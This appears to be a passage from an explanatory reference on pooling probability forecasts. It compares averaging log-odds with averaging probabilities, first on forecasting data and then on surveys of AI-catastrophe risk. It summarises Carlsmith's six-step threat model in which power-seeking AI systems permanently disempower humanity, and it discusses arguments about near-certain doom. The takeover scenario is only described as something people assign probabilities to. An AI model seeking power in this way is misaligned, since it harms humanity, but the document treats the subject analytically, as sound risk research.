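In most tests on real forecasts, averaging log-odds has beaten averaging probabilities, usually by a small margin. Much of the margin seems to come from the crowds being underconfident, which favored the more extreme answers that averaging log-odds tends to give. Averaging probabilities may do better where forecasters are overconfident, but the evidence for that comes mostly from theory and simulation.

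### Geopolitical forecasts

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters and told them that their performance would be measured by Brier score.

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled predictions by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their method averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a single factor, so it is logarithmic pooling followed by extremizing. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a post about pooling methods, their method had a better Brier score than several other rules, including the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the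 beta-transformed linear pool. Sevilla, who relies on this test more than on any other, reports that the plain average of log-odds also beat the mean and the median, though some more complex methods did better.

The extremizing factor was fitted to the same data used to test it, an advantage that nobody has when forecasting the future. The plain average of log-odds has no factor to fit, so its lead over the average of probabilities is easier to trust than the extremized version's larger lead.

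In the paper on information diversity, Satopää and colleagues ran a smaller test on the tournament's "superforecasters", the top 1% from the previous year. The test covered 44 people and 123 events, 23 of which happened. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts, and the researchers replaced forecasts of 0% with 0.1% and forecasts of 100% with 99.9%.

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
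|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Their own method | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Apart from rounding, the Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus 0.152, which is the score for giving every event a 19% probability, the share that happened. Averaging probabilities improves on that score by 13%, averaging log-odds by 16%, and the paper's own method by 19%.

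Satopää and colleagues' method estimates how much information the forecasters share from the spread of forecasts on each question, then extremizes accordingly. It needs no past outcomes, so its score can't be due to hindsight. But they present the exercise as a demonstration on a simple example rather than a thorough evaluation. With 123 events, a gap of 0.004 between the two plain averages is also weak evidence.

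They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because team members already share most of what they know. Across the Good Judgment Project, the more expert people considered themselves, the less extremizing their average needed. An extremizing factor that worked for one crowd may therefore be quite wrong for another.

*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest improvement. It compared correcting forecasts for miscalibration before and after averaging, and averaging probabilities and log-odds. The best of the simpler models corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log-odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. A more elaborate version that allowed for differences between individuals improved the score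 by 28.2%. Because the best method both corrected the forecasts and averaged log-odds, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from log-odds. They do suggest that correcting people's probabilities can matter a great deal, and neither plain average makes that correction.

### Trivia in groups of four

A much older experiment found little difference between the rules. In *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, Seaver (1978) asked ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, to give probabilities for questions with two possible answers. They answered twenty such questions under each of five arrangements, ranging from no contact to discussion until everyone agreed. Seaver combined their individual answers using several formulas, including a linear average and a weighted geometric mean.

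The two kinds of average performed about equally well. Sevilla points out that the individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, where the choice of rule matters less. For two equally weighted probabilities in that range, the two averages differ by at most about 12 percentage points, and usually by much less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the rules perform equally well on extreme forecasts.

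Seaver was more interested in whether group members should talk to each other. Discussion made their probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated, and a simple average of the probabilities they gave before any contact generally scored as well as the answers they gave after it. The averages were also clearly better calibrated than the individuals. Exchanging reasons can help, as it would in Ord's card game, but in Seaver's groups any benefit was too small to improve the scores.

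### The Metaculus record

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events and can revise their forecasts as news arrives. A commenter who writes as Simon M tested Sevilla's recommendation on 847 yes-or-no questions from the site. The median question had 78 forecasters. He applied each rule twice, once weighting all forecasts equally and once giving recent forecasts more weight.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recency weights |
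|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Average the log-odds and extremize by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

Averaging log-odds scored better than averaging probabilities in all four columns, even on the Brier score, for which the matching pool in Neyman and Roughgarden's theory is linear. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, which covers only comparisons between a pool and a forecaster picked at random. With recency weights, the difference in log score is 0.022, which is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 69.1% every time instead of 67.6%.

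Recency weighting improved accuracy more than the choice of averaging rule did. Switching from probabilities to log-odds lowered the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.006 to 0.008, while adding recency weights lowered it by 0.014 to 0.016. Averaging probabilities with recency weights scored 0.122, compared with 0.130 for averaging log-odds without them.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight. It numbers the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 78 forecasts, the newest has about 13 times the weight of the 39th. Old forecasts often go out of date while a question is open, so it isn't surprising that discounting them helps.

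Timing may also explain part of the advantage of log-odds. In the simulation of forecasters who watch the same process, extreme forecasts warranted more weight because they tended to be made later. If the same is true on Metaculus, averaging log-odds partly makes up for not knowing when people made their forecasts, and its advantage should shrink once the weights account for timing. It does shrink, from 0.008 to 0.006 on the Brier score and from 0.029 to 0.022 on the log score.

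Metaculus also published its own prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. It scored 0.110 and 0.359, the best in the comparison, but on only 722 of the questions. Simon M later noted that it had recently been doing worse, so the case for weighting by track record is weaker than for weighting by recency.

The geometric mean of the probabilities, without the rescaling that makes it coherent, initially did slightly better than the average of log-odds, scoring 0.114 against 0.116 with recency weights. Leaving out the rescaling lowers every estimate, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate how likely the events in the questions were. When Sevilla reversed the questions, so that "yes" became "no", the advantage disappeared. In a later rerun, the unscaled mean no longer did better even with the questions as written, and he stopped recommending it.

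### Is it only extremizing?

Mennen's explanation for results like these is that the crowds in the tests were underconfident, so anything that made their forecasts more extreme would have helped. Averaging log-odds does this because it gives more extreme answers than averaging probabilities. He expects that averaging probabilities would do just as well if its results were made equally extreme.

Sevilla tested this on the Metaculus data. He extremized both averages by every factor from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and compared the best version of each. The Brier scores were identical. Averaging log-odds still did slightly better on the log score, and its best extremizing factor was lower, as Mennen's explanation implies.

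So Mennen is right about most of the advantage, at least on Metaculus. The remaining lead on the log score could reflect real information in extreme forecasts, since that score is sensitive to differences near 0% and 100% that barely affect the Brier score. But Sevilla acknowledges that he chose both factors after seeing the answers, and a small lead in one data set could easily be luck.

The superforecaster results point slightly the other way. If averaging log-odds only made the same forecasts more extreme, it should mainly improve calibration, because moving every forecast of 80% to 90% doesn't change which events are grouped together. But most of the gain was in resolution, which rose from 0.045 to 0.048, while miscalibration fell only from 0.026 to 0.025. However, with 123 events sorted into groups, a few events near the edge of a group could produce a difference of that size.

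Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, by the site's own measure. If underconfidence fully explained the advantage of log-odds, that advantage should have mostly disappeared. Simon M's later comparison, which uses recency weights throughout, shows only a modest change.

| Questions | Brier, probabilities | Brier, log-odds | Log score, probabilities | Log score, log-odds |
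|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 856 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.391 | 0.370 |
| Most recent 330 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.310 | 0.290 |

The gap in Brier score narrowed from 0.006 to 0.004, but all the scores improved, so the gap stayed almost the same relative to them. The gap in log score stayed at about 0.02. Averaging log-odds can therefore remain the better plain average after a crowd's forecasts have improved. This does not refute Mennen, because a crowd's median can be nearly calibrated while the average of its probabilities is still underconfident.

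Extremizing beyond the plain average of log-odds is riskier. In the first Metaculus comparison, a factor of 2.5 improved the recency-weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. That factor turns a pooled estimate of 90% into 99.6%. If the event doesn't happen, the log score for that question is 5.5 instead of 2.3, so a few such misses outweigh many small gains.

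After Neyman suggested a smaller factor, Sevilla tried 1.5 and found that it performed best, including on the most recent 330 questions. Simon M objected that unless a set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, some factor would always have improved it in hindsight. Sevilla then suggested a fairer test: choosing the factor that worked best on the last 100 questions and applying it to the ones that follow. When Simon M tried this over about 200 questions, it performed almost the same as the plain average of log-odds and the median, and only marginally better than either. Sevilla had put the chance that such a factor would perform best over the next 100 questions at about 70%, and Simon M offered to bet against him at those odds.

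### Repeated runs of a language model

Forecasting systems built on language models pose a similar problem, because one system can give a different probability each time it runs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares ways of pooling several runs on the same question. Averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. The paper reports a preference for log-odds on one benchmark but calls it "empirical, not formal".

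The formal argument supports averaging probabilities. The Brier score is a squared error, so the average probability never scores worse on a question than the runs do on average. Averaging log-odds has no such guarantee, as the earlier example of 10% and 50% shows.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives two practical reasons why log-odds may have helped anyway. Averaging log-odds preserves more of the runs' confidence when they agree. It is also less affected by failed runs, which the system records as 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, averaging probabilities gives 86%, while averaging log-odds gives about 91%.

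This second benefit has little to do with forecasting. A failed run contains no judgment about the question, and leaving it out would give 95% under either rule. Repeated runs of one system also mostly share the same information and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have investigated separately. This weakens the reason for preferring a more extreme pooled estimate.

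### When the forecasters are overconfident

In the geopolitical and Metaculus tests, the crowds' average forecasts were not extreme enough. Experts who give ranges for unknown quantities often err in the opposite direction, by making the ranges too narrow. In research that Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1982, the ranges commonly contained only 40% to 60% of the true values.

Epidemiologists combine forecasts of this kind, usually from computer models that each give a distribution for the number of cases or deaths. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, review the theory and compare linear pooling with quantile averaging on simulated outbreaks. Quantile averaging, also called the Vincent average, takes the average of the models' medians as the combined median, the average of their 90th percentiles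 as the combined 90th percentile, and so on.

Averaging quantiles differs from logarithmic pooling, though both often give narrower forecasts than linear pooling. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference between linear pooling and averaging quantiles with two bell curves, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The table presents these curves as forecasts of new cases and adds the logarithmic pool, which is calculated by multiplying the curves together, taking the square root and rescaling.

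| Method | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 110 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 110 | 12.7 | 57% |
| Averaged quantiles | 110 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 116 | 6.3 | 83% |

When two forecasts are combined, the logarithmic pool moves towards the more confident one, while the average of their quantiles stays halfway between them. How well averaged quantiles perform is therefore weak evidence of how well averaging log-odds performs. Averaging quantiles also does not work for a yes-or-no question such as whether AI causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0, some of the averaged quantiles would be one half, which is not a possible outcome.

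The advice about overconfidence does carry over. Howerton and colleagues report that linear pooling can give the better-calibrated result when the individual forecasts are too narrow and their centres differ somewhat, much as it did for the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example. Their simulations show how the methods behave under known conditions but do not score them against real epidemics.

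When there is no track record, they recommend deciding what the disagreement means. If each forecast describes a different possible future, the pool should keep their differences, which linear pooling does. If the forecasts are noisy measurements of the same thing, the differences are errors, and averaging quantiles cancels some of them out. Sevilla makes much the same distinction between rival models and considered opinions, but his alternative to linear pooling is averaging log-odds.

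### Why the results don't settle extreme cases

The two rules differ most on probabilities that the tests barely cover. Simon M's script recorded every Metaculus forecast on a scale from 1% to 99%, so it couldn't distinguish a forecast of 99% from one of 99.99%. In the main example, with a weight of 90% on a 99.9% risk and 10% on a 5% risk, the logarithmic pool leaves a one in 374 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Capping probabilities at 99% would raise that chance to about one in 48, while the linear pool's risk estimate would fall only from 90.4% to 89.6%.

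A wider scale would not be enough, because checking very high probabilities takes many questions. About 3,000 forecasts of 99.9% would have to come true in a row before we could be 95% confident that such forecasts fail no more than one time in a thousand. Simon M had 847 questions in total, and most were presumably far less certain. The Brier score makes the problem worse, because when an event happens, the scores for forecasts of 99% and 99.9% differ by only about 0.0001. Two rules could therefore have equal Brier scores and still treat extreme forecasts very differently.

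Another difference is that each probability in the human tests was one person's overall answer, which already allowed for the ways the event might or might not happen. No test scored forecasts made by listing rival scenarios, giving each a weight and a conditional probability, and pooling the results. Such a test could be run on ordinary questions, and it could show whether people's weights are so badly calibrated that the law of total probability gives poor forecasts, even though the law itself is correct.

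Conditional probabilities are hard to check even after the forecast date has passed. Howerton and colleagues point out that a scenario's assumptions seldom match reality exactly, so it is unclear what to compare its projections with. If a forecaster gives a 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid AI progress and 2% under slow progress, at most one of those conditions will come true, and perhaps neither in the form she described.

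Finally, the questions were about ordinary events. One asked whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013, and another whether the EU would approve a banking union by March of that year. Forecasters could draw on similar cases and learn from their mistakes within months. None of the questions resembled one about an unprecedented global catastrophe. Adding old predictions of human extinction wouldn't help, because people can score them only if humanity has survived, so every scored prediction has turned out false. The rule that gave the lower probability would therefore always look better, however large the risk had been.

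## What happens when the rules are applied to real estimates of AI catastrophe?

The same answers from 42 people can produce a risk of AI catastrophe of 1.6%, 9.65% or 18.7%, depending on how one pools them. The answers come from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that Alex Bates, posting as Froolow, wrote for a contest seeking arguments against the Future Fund's views on AI. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the risk from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. Open Philanthropy, another funder, later awarded the essay a $25,000 third prize in its own contest, but noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

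### A chain of six steps

Bates borrowed the structure from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems with safe aims are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

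In its question, the Future Fund took the invention of AGI for granted and excluded deliberate misuse, so Bates dropped the first step and added one about misuse. Readers of three online forums with an interest in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Fourteen of the 42 respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. The averages in this table are averages of log-odds, converted back to probabilities.

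| Step, given the ones before it | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
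| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked about the whole chain at once | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates thought that multiplying averages hid the uncertainty in each step, and ran 5,000 simulations instead. Each simulation drew one person's answer separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. The results ranged from around one in a million to above 50%. About half were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Averaging the log-odds of these results gave 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate of the risk. Averaging them as probabilities gave 9.65%.

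The results vary so widely because a low answer changes a product more than a high one. Six steps of 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%. Bates concluded that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the risk.

That conclusion holds for a typical simulated world but not for the average across all simulated worlds. Suppose each step is equally likely to be 25% or 95%, independently of the others. The average for each step is still 60%, and the average product is still 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Pooling the possible products logarithmically instead gives 1.4%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the logarithmic pool but doesn't change the linear one.

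### The coins and the button

One reader objected to the 1.6% estimate with a coin-toss example. A fair coin decides which of two biased coins you toss next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second toss is heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The same method also gives tails a 9.9% chance, so the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

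However, Bates had taken the geometric mean of the odds, which the essay often called just the "geometric mean". The odds in the example are 99 and 1/99, and their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%. The example therefore doesn't count against the essay's method, but Bates corrected the wording.

But it fails only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%. The same reader offered another game, in which you win if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads. The second coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Pressing a button pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. If the two kinds of coin are equally likely, the average chance of winning is 25% and each press earns $5 on average. The logarithmic pool is about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11 per press, so someone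 who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet.

This version still holds after the correction, and Bates's own results support it. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in one of those worlds, they alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

The simulation method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, a question it suited better than Bates's. If a coin toss decided whether the universe held ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that there were none. The average number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to the chance that any exist. In Bates's simulations, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the average of the results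 is the overall chance. If a coin toss sets that probability at 3% or 33%, the overall chance is 18%.

### Does the distribution matter more than the average?

Bates had only a weak preference for averaging log-odds and replied that the argument over averages missed the point of the essay. Bates argued that a world with very little AI risk needs different policies from one with a great deal, and that a plan for the average risk may suit neither, just as a shop could not sell trousers made for the average number of legs per person, which is slightly below two.

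Bates also gave the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder tells you that houses wired by someone named Smith have a 50% risk and the others about 1%. It then makes sense to find out who wired your house before you pay for expensive insurance. This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we are in, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6%. But until you know who did the wiring, a fair price for the insurance still depends on the average risk.

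The survey can't show that AI risk is divided in this way. Suppose one person says 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on luck that nobody can foresee. Another says 50% because he thinks the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. Bates would have recorded the same number for both. The simulated risks vary because people disagreed, and Bates treats that range of opinions as a range of possible worlds when concluding that we probably live in one with a risk below 3%.

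### Mixing one person's optimism with another's pessimism

Drawing the estimate for each step from a random respondent assumes that someone who is hopeful about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be hopeful about the next. A commenter showed how much this assumption can matter with an example in which one forecaster gives 10% to each of the six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99% to each, for a total of 94%. The table shows their pooled estimate calculated in three ways, alongside the same calculations for Bates's survey.

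| Order of work | Two forecasters, linear | Two forecasters, logarithmic | Survey, linear | Survey, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 20.6% | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then pool | 2.6% | 0.10% | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 47% | 0.40% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Under the linear rule, the first two rows agree, and the third is higher because it preserves each person's optimism or pessimism across steps. Under the logarithmic rule, all three differ. Most answers within a step are above 50%, and the highest ones raise the pooled estimate. After multiplication, most totals are far below 50%, and the smallest ones lower it. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the logarithmic rule at a different stage.

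Bates checked the correlations between steps and judged them too small to change the conclusion. But a few people gave most of the low answers. Of the 42 respondents, five gave one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If those 19 answers had been spread at random, we would expect about 0.3 people to have given three or more, but three people did. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average probability of 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

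A defender of averaging log-odds agreed that the essay's main fault was assuming independence, and suggested pooling each person's total by log-odds instead. This is reasonable because the totals are opinions rather than rival hypotheses, but each person's answers give two totals. The pooled estimate is 2.3% if each total is calculated by multiplying the person's probabilities for the steps, and 23.2% if it is the answer the person gave when asked about the whole chain at once.

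Bates called the answers consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%. But that comparison multiplies the average answers for each step, and the tenfold gap appears only when each person's own answers are multiplied. People asked about the whole chain may forget that every step has to happen, as Bates thinks. Or people asked step by step may not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, and so give answers that are too low, as several critics of such chains believe. The survey can't show which mistake is larger.

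The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, and the logarithmic pool rose to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

### One model with many settings

Bates varied the probabilities in the chain but did little to test its structure. One basic check, merging some of the steps to leave four, hardly changed the logarithmic pool. A search for other models had found eleven, but ten of them were Carlsmith's steps with reviewers' own numbers. Critics objected that the chain makes catastrophe require six things in a row, when there may be many separate routes to it, each sufficient on its own.

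The objection is strong because the method favours whichever outcome needs fewer things to happen. Suppose instead that survival requires six things to go right, and that people's answers for each are again 10% or 99%, mixed at random. The average chance of survival is then 2.6%, which makes catastrophe 97% likely. The logarithmic pool gives survival a 0.1% chance, which makes catastrophe 99.9% likely. The arithmetic is the same as before with the outcomes swapped.

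Bates accepted that uncertainty about the model needed a separate essay, and added that a different model could also lower the risk in question, for example if it made deliberate misuse more likely than loss of control. Even Sevilla averages probabilities across rival models. Someone who gives Carlsmith's chain a 70% weight and a 9.65% risk, and gives the other 30% to a model with many routes and a 60% risk, should put the total at about 25%. Doubts about the model would then affect that person's estimate more than everything measured in the simulations.

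### Four famous estimates

Public figures' estimates show how much a logarithmic pool depends on who is in the group. The next table uses four estimates from the beginning of this reference: Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Yudkowsky at 95% (a lower limit), Hinton at 15% (the middle of his range) and LeCun at 0.01% (an upper limit). None of the four needs clipping, because none is zero.

| Who is included | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
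|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 52.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Without Yampolskiy | 36.7% | 6.5% | 15% |
| Without LeCun | 70.0% | 97.0% | 95% |

With all four estimates included, Yampolskiy's and LeCun's cancel out almost exactly and the three methods agree. Removing either one moves the linear pool by less than 20 percentage points, but the logarithmic pool falls to 6.5% without Yampolskiy and rises to 97% without LeCun. With so few estimates, the median is nearly as unstable. None of these numbers is a sensible estimate of the risk, because the four men define catastrophe differently and were not chosen as a fair sample.

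### What surveys of researchers report

Surveys with hundreds of respondents are steadier. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. The group's *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the latest round in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. About one in ten of those invited replied. On the general question, respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3% and a median of 10% that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

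The mean is the linear pool with equal weights. The median doesn't depend on how far out the highest and lowest answers are, which is useful when some people type 0% or 100% without much thought. Neither is the logarithmic pool, which can't be calculated from the published summaries. Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, and the logarithmic pool depends on their exact values.

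Suppose that a quarter of the researchers say 5%, a quarter say 15%, a quarter say 50%, and the rest say 1% or less. This invented group roughly matches the real quartiles and mean.

| Answer of the lowest quarter | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 9.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 10% |
| One in a million | 17.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0% | 17.5% | 0% | 10% |

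Someone who answers a survey in a few minutes may use both 0.1% and one in a million to mean "very unlikely". The logarithmic pool counts the difference as evidence, so the lower answer reduces the pooled estimate by a factor of five.

The choice of statistic also affects how much more worried researchers appear to have become. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Between 2023 and 2024, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose by about an eighth. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 51% of researchers gave 10% or more across the three wordings used in 2024. If slightly more than one in a hundred had answered below 10% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

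News reports sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% figure from 2023 the "mean prediction", but the actual mean was three times as high.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave their probabilities of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

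| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Existential risk summit, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | About 50% | 50.5% |

People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such events, so the higher figures are weak evidence about the risk itself. By contrast, AI Impacts thinks the researchers' sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

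The same percentage can also refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. But those experts were estimating the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards are added. Either outcome would fall far short of extinction, and a single severe cyberattack might cause the financial loss.

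Small changes in wording also have large effects on forecasts of timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for machines that can do human work differed by more than 69 years between two descriptions of those machines. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round of the survey, and the people who ran it aren't sure why.

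### Forecasters who answered zero

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, usually reports medians, and the spread of answers in its 2022 tournament on existential risk shows why. Participants read background material and debated each other. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero, and some people answered exactly zero.

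A logarithmic pool of such answers requires replacing each zero with a positive number. One in a million and one in a quadrillion are both defensible readings of "impossible". If ten of the 88 superforecasters had answered zero, using a quadrillionth instead of a millionth would make the logarithmic pool about ten times lower. The linear pool would fall by roughly one in nine million, and the median wouldn't change.

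Changing the format of the question can have an even larger effect. When asked for a percentage, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. When the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was one in 30 million. No pooling rule can correct answers that shift by a factor of more than a million with the question's format. Track records don't help in choosing which experts to trust either, since the institute later found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

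Medians can also mislead when the estimates are conditional, as in LEAP's 2026 survey of the risks under slow and rapid progress, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give rapid progress probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and put the risk in that case at 10%, 1% and 90% respectively. If slow progress carries no risk, their total risk estimates are 1%, 0.5% and 81%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the median probability of rapid progress by the median risk gives 5%.

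LEAP's published figure for rapid progress can't be used as the missing weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain of a 23% to 77% split would give that answer while seeing no chance that most panelists would choose the rapid scenario. To combine LEAP's two conditional risks into one number, the institute would need each expert's own probability for every scenario. It could then calculate a total risk for each expert before pooling the totals.

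## Does the ceiling rule out near-certain doom?

Someone can average probabilities across scenarios and still be 99% sure of catastrophe, but only if she gives almost no weight to scenarios in which people have a real chance of avoiding it. Moderates, who take the risk seriously but think near-certainty goes too far, doubt that anyone can justify such lopsided weights. Their argument runs like this:

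1. Exactly one of several rival scenarios is true, so the overall risk is the weighted average of their risks.
2. At least one benign scenario deserves a substantial weight, such as 10%.
3. Catastrophe is unlikely in that scenario, at 5% for example.
4. Therefore the overall risk is at most 90.5%, and 99% is too high.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is just the law of total probability, so a pessimist has to deny the second or third premise.

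### A budget for survival

What she has to deny is easier to see in terms of survival, meaning avoiding catastrophe. The overall chance of survival is the sum of each scenario's weight multiplied by the chance of survival in that scenario. For her overall estimate of catastrophe to reach 99%, that sum must be at most 1%.

| Scenario | Weight | Risk | Contribution to the risk | Contribution to survival |
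|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 80% | 99% | 79.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Middling | 15% | 60% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 88.7% | 11.3% |

The person in this example gives 80% to a scenario in which catastrophe is nearly certain, and only 5% to one in which it is unlikely. Yet her total probability of catastrophe is about 89%, while the logarithmic pool of the same inputs is about 97%.

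She can't reach 99% by adjusting the weights a little, because 99% is the highest risk on her list and any weight on the other two scenarios pulls the average below it. Even if she raised the risk in the grim scenario to 99.9%, reaching 99% would require cutting the combined weight of the other two from 20% to at most 1.7%, assuming she kept them in the same proportions.

Reaching 95% is easier. She could keep all the weights if the middling and mild scenarios had an average risk of 79% instead of 47.5%. Pessimists who want to keep an open mind about how AI will develop therefore need to show that the alternatives are dangerous too.

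### When being wrong doesn't help

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, argues along these lines in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. He imagines a conversation in which Alice thinks an AI takeover or human extinction is very likely, because every plausible scenario she has heard of ends in one or the other. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so she should lower her estimate. Langosco thinks their real disagreement is about what happens when people make mistakes.

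He calls modern aviation a "default-success" case because, after decades of engineering, a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. A new computer program is a "default-failure" case because fixing one bug doesn't help if a second would crash the program anyway. If advanced AI is like the new program, uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. Similarly, if a system looks insecure to a company's head of software security, the fact that she may misunderstand it shouldn't make her feel safer.

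Langosco adds that general uncertainty gives no particular reason to cap Alice's estimate at 80% instead of 1% or 0.1%. The argument from the ceiling avoids this weakness because it starts from a specific benign scenario and assigns it a weight and a risk. This is close to the concrete reasons for optimism that Langosco asks Bob for, such as grounds for thinking that countries could agree to wait while researchers solve the problem.

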